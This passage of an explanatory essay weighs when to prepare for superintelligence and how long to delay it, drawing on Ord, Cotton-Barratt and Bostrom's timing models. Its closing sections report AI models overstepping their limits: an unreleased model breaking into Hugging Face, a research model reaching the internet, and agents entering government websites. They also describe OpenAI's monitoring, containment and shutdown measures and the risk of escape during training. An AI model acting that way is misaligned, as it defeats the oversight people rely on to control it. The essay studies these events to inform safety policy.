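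Their most interesting example is a bargain that is possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make this deal. The winner may also be too powerful for anyone to punish if it breaks its promise, so negotiators would need a way to enforce the deal. Working that out would take time, which is another reason to begin early.

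Opportunities can also open later. Ord points out that by 2035 AI might have caused so much unemployment that voters demand strict regulation. A campaigner who finds no support for a law today may do better to draft it now and wait for public opinion to change.

### Whether later workers will know more

The case for waiting is strongest when people don't yet know what they are preparing for. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that she could have chosen better if she had waited, because another risk was greater, another part of the AI problem was more critical, regulation would have helped more, or ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway.

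Because of this, Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In the example above, work has a 58% chance of being ready in time if it starts now and a 38% chance if it starts in five years. Starting now therefore makes sense only if the work, when ready in time, would be at least 66% as useful as work started in five years. If it would be only a tenth as useful, it is better to wait.

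But other kinds of work are more valuable early:

- **Setting a course.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, they lose less by finding out sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who studies at 20 can use what they learned for longer than someone who studies at 50.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.
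- **Work in stages.** Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research is like that too.

Ord was least sure about the last of these, because the examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most. He thought using labour for growth or for finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended focusing mainly on those things and on self-improvement for the next decade, and doing more of the research on specific risks afterwards. He also wanted some specific research early, partly to find out whether the risks were credible and partly because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to survive.

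Ord's advice depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey at the time, 174 experts gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for building up resources ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule it is now time for more research on specific risks. Many forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can study systems that companies have built instead of guessing what advanced AI will look like.

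### Importance without influence

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly, is a reason to wait for better information. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raises the possibility that people have little to gain from working early on a technology, however important it turns out to be. He asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the Industrial Revolution go better in a way that would still matter today. It isn't clear that he could have done much, or that people who were around for the early development of the wheel, steel or electricity could have either.

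Garfinkel argues that leverage is what matters. To have leverage over something, people need it to be able to go either way, the result to last for a very long time, and the good and bad outcomes to be distinguishable in advance. Importance is probably necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient. If it takes a thousand years for people to hand control to machines, he is not optimistic that anyone working today could have much influence on how that goes.

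This is a good reply to anyone who argues that we should work on superintelligence now because it will eventually transform the world. But Garfinkel still saw reasons to work on AI. He rejected Ng's argument because nobody can confidently rule out major developments within 30 years. He also thought that work on AI safety and governance could at least plausibly help, which put it ahead of most alternatives. And he thought fewer than a hundred people were doing that work with the very long term in mind.

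Alignment is also a better candidate for leverage than the steam engine was. If misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, the outcome could go either way, would be permanent, and is easy to judge. It is less certain that research today affects the outcome. That depends on how much today's systems have in common with the dangerous ones.

### What people can leave to more capable AI

People who wait may also get much better tools. One could therefore argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make our other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve the other problems for us.

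MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is sometimes right. If AI will soon make it far easier to discover drugs, a scientist who searches for them by hand today affects only the few years before that happens. They suggest preparing now in three kinds of case, and otherwise leaving the problem until later:

| Reason to prepare now | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI that can solve it | A small group uses moderately advanced AI to seize power |
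| A chance to solve it will disappear first | A deal between countries that don't yet know who will win |
| Preparation would bring AI's help sooner, or to more people | Changing the rules that stop officials from using the best AI |

In the first example, superintelligence would come too late because the people who had seized power would control it. The third kind of case is easy to overlook. If AI is improving very quickly, getting its help a few months sooner could get a huge amount of extra work done at a crucial time. People can prepare for that now by collecting data, writing precise questions, and getting decision-makers used to taking advice from AI.

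By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

The test is useful, but people have to apply it to each part of a job. Suppose AI tools available in five years would cut our eight-year preparation to three years. Waiting for them would cause no delay, because we would finish in year 8 either way. But suppose four of the eight years are negotiations that AI can't shorten, and the tools reduce the other four to one. If we waited, we would finish in year 10 instead of year 8, and our chance of being in time would fall from 58% to 50%. It would be better to start negotiating now and leave the rest until the tools arrive, if the two parts can run separately.

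Alignment itself fails the test, since nobody can ask an aligned superintelligence to work out how to build the first one. People could still leave some of the work to weaker AI, but only if they can trust that AI or check its work, and they need to start developing ways to do that now.

### Whether enough other people will do the work

Many people will have time to work on a danger that is far away, but only people working today can help with one that comes soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015) models this difference in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years).

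He assumes that nobody knows how difficult the problem is, so that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth less the more work other people do. If a problem will receive 100 years of researchers' time, one more year adds about ten times as much as it would to a problem that will receive 1,000. The value of extra work on the soon problem, divided by its value on the later one, is

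(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total effort that the problem will receive. The subscripts stand for soon and later.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that the problem would receive ten times as much effort if AI came later. Multiplying these gives 3.3, which would make extra work on AI coming soon about three times as valuable as extra work on AI coming later.

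That model leaves out the growth that Ord emphasised. In a second model, work today attracts more workers, who attract still more. Adding 1% to the work done so far therefore adds 1% to the total at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, rather than on the total effort. The researchers' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

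Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models and that both kinds of work are worth doing. The individual guesses varied too much for either figure to be reliable. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every factor and 153 with the highest. The more reliable general lesson is that an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability suggests, because fewer people will have had time to prepare for it. If the researchers had thought both periods equally likely and kept their other guesses, the first model would have given 15 instead of 3.3.

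He also suggests that people might neglect this work because it will probably look foolish afterwards, even if it was the right decision. If someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases the event will look in hindsight as if it had never been possible, and they will seem to have wasted their time. This makes it hard to ask people to spend 20 years on the work.

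### What forecasters know about dates

All these calculations depend on a guess about when the capability will arrive, and forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours, he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had got longer when those timelines began to shorten again. By July 2026 his own had shortened by about a year. He thought AI research could plausibly be fully automated in 2028, but still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

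In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update brought its dates only slightly closer. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the whole group to move up its date for AI that could replace a company's researchers to 2027. Lifland and colleagues report that until then even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Nine days after the group published its new forecast, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

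Others expect to wait decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee points out that this will make it hard to judge in 2027 whether the prediction came true.

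Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take between six and 18. This is some reason to think 2050 is too late. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who underestimate next year's models can still be right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate.

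How much these swings matter depends on the lead time. For work starting in 2026, moving a date from 2030 to 2028 could mean that a three-year project finishes too late, but an eight-year project would miss both dates. The value of the longer project depends mainly on the chance that the capability arrives after 2034, which may hardly change when someone's median moves by a year or two.

### Sceptics who expect the danger later

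People who disagree about whether to start now may partly disagree about dates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 forecasters in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical about the danger from AI, and the other 11 were experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

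The forecasters in the study barely changed their minds. By the end, the median concerned forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%. The median sceptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe.

The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI kills everyone, halves the population, or makes people's lives very bad by their own assessment. These were the median answers:

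| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians from separate questions don't have to add up.) So the groups were closer about the next thousand years than about the period to 2100. But the study's summary compares 20% and 0.12% with 40% and 30%, which changes both the period and the outcomes. If we keep the date at 2100 and change only the outcomes, the concerned group's figure goes from about 170 times the sceptics' to about five times, although the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the gap to 10 points. The disagreement was therefore largely about when a disaster would happen, but partly about whether AI would kill everyone or do something less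 final.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at intellectual work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, and about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still require people, robots to lag behind, and society to control powerful AI or decide not to use it widely.

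If the sceptics are right, much of today's specific research will turn out to be premature, for the reasons Ord gave. But their own figures don't support doing nothing. A 7.6% chance of a disaster on that scale before 2100 is very high, and many of them found their forecasts worrying. One said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

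The study also suggests that waiting for the two sides to agree would be a poor plan. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. A government that waited until 2030 for the experts to settle their differences would use up several years and probably find them still arguing. (These forecasts are from 2023, and some of the participants may have changed their minds since.)

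### Planning for a wide range of dates

In March 2026 Ord argued that people should have "broad" timelines, rather than short or long ones, because experts disagree so much and nobody can show which of them is right. His median date was 2038 for AI that was doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if misaligned. He gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and 100 years after he wrote. Even Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, gave a range from 2027 to after 2050 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

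Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick a convenient date because the experts can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear. By then, only crude, hasty measures may be possible.

A broad range also means that long projects can be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he saw a one in five chance that AI would transform the world before then. The book would therefore keep 80% of its value. He made that estimate before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and many people would now give a higher figure. But even if the chance were 60%, the book would keep 40% of its value. Writing it would still be the better choice if its full value were more than two and a half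 times that of something he could finish straight away.

Projects such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising to a senior job in government take years, but he thinks they can have effects many times larger than anything a person could do in a few months. He would like governments to prepare much more for AI arriving soon, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety pay too little attention to it arriving late.

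There is a good argument that most people should still concentrate on early dates. Work aimed at an early arrival often remains useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year plan may be useless if AI comes in three. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and Cotton-Barratt's model shows that extra help counts for more when there is less help overall. These reasons could justify a short horizon for most of the work, though not necessarily all of it.

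Ord's solution is to divide the work among people so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. Someone who can influence a company or a law this year should do that, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI might come first. This takes some coordination, because people who read the same forecasts may all prepare for the same date.

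Suppose a team that studies what happens inside AI models has to choose between spending 18 months building a monitor that catches some kinds of misbehaviour and spending eight years trying to explain completely how the models work.

With the dates in our example, an 18-month project has a 91% chance of being ready in time, compared with 58% for an eight-year project. The longer project is the better choice only if it would be at least 1.6 times as valuable. If it is also only a quarter as likely to work, it has to be more than six times as valuable. A complete explanation of a model's workings might well be that valuable, because it could let people check a superintelligence's goals directly. But a team that doubted it could succeed would have good reason to choose the shorter project. If every team did the same, nobody would have the explanation ready, even in the 30% of cases where they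 had at least 15 years to produce it.

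## Calculating how long a delay is worth

If safety work is going to finish late, people can also try to delay superintelligence. Someone may think it should come eventually, because it could cure diseases and protect people from other dangers, and still want to wait while it gets safer. How long they should wait depends on how quickly a launch becomes safer and what people lose in the meantime.

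### A formula for when to launch

Binder's 2021 model of this choice is the simplest. Bostrom calls it minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It compares the background risk of living without superintelligence with the transition risk of launching it. In the model, a successful launch ends the background risk.

Let λ be the background hazard and *R* the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe. Safety work makes *R* fall at a rate γ, so that *R*(*t*) = *R*₀*e*^(−γ*t*). To come through, humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself. The chance of both is

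*P*(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *R*(*t*))

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, which is worth γ*R* per unit of time. It also exposes people to more background risk, which costs λ(1 − *R*). They should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

*R* = λ/(λ + γ)

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1%. The table shows how long this takes from a starting risk of 20%. Launching immediately would give an 80% chance of survival in every row.

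| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |

An annual hazard of 2.5% is roughly the death rate of someone with 40 years left to live. So under the same formula, waiting 30 years can be best for someone who wants to prevent human extinction and not waiting at all best for someone who wants to avoid their own death, even if they agree about every fact concerning AI.

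A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war might also use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole should. If it uses a hazard of 1%, it will launch when the risk falls to 9%, although everyone else would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead this government to launch at once. Without the technique, it would have launched in about three years at a slightly higher risk, so the technique does harm only if others would have used those years to change the government's mind or make the launch much safer.

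In the model, it is always best to launch eventually, however dangerous the system is. If safety work achieves nothing, γ is zero and the best time to launch is immediately, even at a risk of 99%. This follows from the assumption that the background hazard never falls towards zero. Disaster is then eventually certain without superintelligence, so even a 1% chance of surviving the launch is an improvement.

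If the hazard does fall, the conclusion can change. In the earlier example of a steadily falling hazard, humanity had a 61% chance of surviving forever. If the launch risk stayed at 50%, never launching would be the better choice, at least for someone who cares only about survival. So anyone who uses the model to argue that we must build superintelligence someday also has to argue that nothing else can make civilisation safe.

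### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *x* raises life expectancy as long as

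(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold assumes superintelligence would let people live very long lives. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Few people would choose between now and never if they could wait for a safer launch. When Bostrom adds safety progress, the best moment to launch is when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + γ)

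where *m*₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). This is Binder's formula with a small correction, because people who wait still get to live through the years before the launch. The table gives some of the best waiting times from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It corrects one misprint that a reader found, in the row for 1%.

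| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

The best launch date is latest when safety progress is moderate, and earlier when progress is very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, people shouldn't wait at all if the risk falls by 1% a year, because too many of them would die before it fell much. If it falls by 99% a year, they should wait only a year, because nearly all the risk will be gone by then.

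The best length of delay also differs from person to person. By Binder's formula, if the risk is 20% and falls at 10% a year, someone with ten years to live should want a launch today, while a child with 80 years left should want to wait about six years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

### A short pause once the system exists

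Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that.

With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10.5%. Waiting another five years would cut it only to about 8%, and at Bostrom's death rate about 12% of the people still alive would die in that time. The best pause is between a few months and a few years in many of his scenarios.

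He also finds that developers should often hurry to build the system so they reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it as they work. The best plan is then to base the length of the pause on the test results, launching soon if they stay good and waiting longer if they don't. This helps only if the people in charge are prepared to act on a bad result.

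### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth

Superintelligence might also make people rich, and economists have asked how much risk that would be worth. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, summarises a model by Charles Jones. In the model, people can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. They decide in advance how long to leave it on, and growth stops when they switch it off.

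Suppose the AI produces 10% growth and a 1% risk of losing everything each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the risk. That stops being true once people value a year of life at ten times what they consume in it, which happens as they get richer and extra consumption matters less to them.

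How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run it for 40 years. They would take a 33% risk of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If well-being is instead 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's, they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk.

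With this second measure, even infinite wealth would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so it would justify a one-time risk of at most one in seven. Doubling everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living would justify a risk of up to one in two. This is why, as Bostrom notes, Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. In an earlier model of Jones's, from 2016, by contrast, it can be best to restrain growth because richer people give up more for safety, as they do in Aschenbrenner's model.

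In the simple version of Jones's 2024 model, waiting doesn't make the AI safer, so people have no reason to delay switching it on and only need to decide when to stop. Houlden also explores versions in which a pause allows safety to improve, which is the kind of model needed to decide whether to delay superintelligence.

### Who counts and who decides

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it ignores everyone who might be born later. The omission is striking because his *Astronomical Waste* helped persuade many people to care about the distant future. In the online discussion, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so is worth working out.

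That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a small change in the view changes the answer a lot. One reader repeated the calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, they should wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

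Bostrom replied to another critic that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. For example, they spend much less on nuclear waste than on services for people alive now. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom's calculation would count only any distress this caused the living as a loss. This seems a good reason to add some weight for the future before using his figures to guide policy.

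Existing people also care about things other than their own health and lifespan. Jan Kulveit objected that many want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end, and that the calculation treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant to the surgery. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives, and that he expects its effects on timing to roughly cancel out because people care about their parents as well as their children. He accepted that not wanting the world to end would need a separate analysis.

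In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström's main demand is that nobody launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since Bostrom can present a case for speed and then say that it follows only from one limited point of view.

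Bostrom responds to the concern about consent by saying that a doctor can work out the trade-offs of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. This is fair, but surgery is a poor model for the decision itself. A patient who takes a 20% risk endangers only himself, while anyone who launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including children who would rather wait.

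Häggström's most alarming example is that launching at once with a 95% risk is sometimes optimal in the model. This is true only when safety work makes no progress. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the optimal wait is 17 years.

The model also compares only two outcomes, long life and death. One reader pointed out that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, even people who care only about themselves should wait longer than Bostrom calculates.

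### Where the rates come from

Nobody has measured the current launch risk or how fast it is falling, yet moving from one row of Bostrom's table to the next can change the best wait by many years. He warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and wants them to take away his more general finding that the best waits are usually short.

That finding is less secure than it looks, because the model's constant death rate overstates the loss of life from a short delay. The model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because people have 40 years left on average. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year. Most people are young or middle-aged, so their chance of dying is low now and will rise later.

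Putting 0.8% into Binder's formula gives a wait of about ten years in the case above, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. The best answer would be somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years. The size of the promised benefit matters just as much. If superintelligence extended lives by 20 years instead of 1,360, Bostrom's own formula would give a wait of about 11 years.

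Ordinary medicine could change the result too. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of ageing will soon drop by 90%. Waiting 50 years for a safe superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of dying than waiting ten years does today. He agrees with readers who say that better longevity medicine, or better ways of preserving bodies for later revival, would justify a slower approach. He doubts that either will reach enough people soon, and his main calculations assume that neither will. But someone who wants to save lives might reasonably fund them before gambling on superintelligence.

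### Whether a pause would backfire

The delay that a formula favours may be impossible to arrange. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. People might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help. A government might exempt its military and so push AI towards weapons. He also lists the two most common practical objections, that a pause builds up unused computing power and that it lets someone else take the lead.

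**Unused computing power.** If companies stop training new models but keep buying chips, they can make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and the longer the pause, the larger the leap. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers would have about 4% more computing power after a two-week pause, and more than six times as much after a two-year pause.

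Such a build-up can cancel the delay a pause was meant to create. In the earlier example, the warning came in year 7 and the danger in year 10, and developers built thirty systems in between. Suppose they instead stop training for two years after the warning, then catch up completely in one. The danger still arrives in year 10, but at the same rate of releases they build only ten systems before then, so each one is a larger advance on the last. Safety researchers get two years to study the existing systems but have fewer new ones to learn from.

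This objection is therefore partly about the size of the steps. It doesn't show that a pause would bring the danger earlier, and if developers only partly caught up afterwards, the pause would still have gained some time. Governments could limit the problem by restricting chips as well as training, or by making developers scale up gradually after the pause.

A company that pauses alone gains only as much time as its lead over its competitors, which Bostrom thinks is a few months at most. That could still be useful if safety progress is fastest just after the system exists. In his scenario above, the first three and a half months cut the risk from 20% to about 14%.

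Whether the leader should use that time depends on who might overtake it. Suppose a launch by the rival would carry a 25% risk. Pausing then lowers the overall risk if the chance of being overtaken is less than about 55%, because at 55% the average of 14% and 25%, weighted by each company's chance of launching first, is 20%. If the rival is just as careful as the leader, being overtaken costs the leader money but doesn't make anyone less safe. A company that cites the danger of being overtaken should therefore explain why it thinks its rivals are more reckless.

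Governments and treaties can produce longer pauses, with different drawbacks.

| Who pauses | How long it can last | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Until a rival catches up | A less careful rival launches first |
| One government | Longer, while the law stands | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| All the main powers | As long as they can enforce it | Secret projects, or a pause that never ends |

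Bostrom worries that a worldwide pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they and their successors may always prefer to wait a little longer. He concedes that competition makes this unlikely at present. An agreement strong enough to end the competition would need a way to decide when to resume.

For now, states are erring in the other direction. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the standard economic result that investors should delay when an investment is extremely uncertain. Yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI, although both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling a race in which each side has a reason to move first. Waiting is valuable to an investor who will still have the opportunity later, but a country that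 expects its rival to launch first may think it will lose the opportunity by waiting.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced work, which gives a small practical test of these arguments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the trouble began when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

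OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, immediately after the break-in, the company halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some work stayed on hold for longer, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many tasks involving Astra. The company gave priority to resuming safety and alignment work.

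During that time, OpenAI isolated risky programs more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, they are supposed to stop the run. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays".

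OpenAI's rivals did not join in. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a pause with other companies, though agreement could be hard to reach. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) adds that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage can use chips freed from training to serve its customers, so a short pause needn't leave the chips idle.

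The second pause came only weeks after the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

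OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

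OpenAI remained among the leaders despite these pauses. GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released later, was one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index. The pauses were also far too short for much computing power to build up. So neither practical objection is a good reason to reject a pause of a week or two, though OpenAI's experience doesn't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

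The safety gained in that time is harder to estimate. The work had the clear goal of keeping models inside their test environments, and OpenAI can point to specific changes. But the first round of changes, which the company was still putting in place in August, did not prevent the incident in September. Better containment also doesn't show that the models have better goals.

Even by Bostrom's measure, a small reduction in risk would justify the September pause. If the pause delayed a successful superintelligence by the full 11 days, about 1.9 million people would die who might otherwise have been saved. That is roughly one person in 4,000, so the pause was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than that. The real delay was probably shorter, since other companies kept working.

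The incidents also count against the first half of Bostrom's advice, to move swiftly until the system exists. He models catastrophe as possible only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. But the AI that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. If a superintelligence could escape during training or testing, part of the transition risk would come before the period when Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest, and developers would need to slow down before they had built the system.
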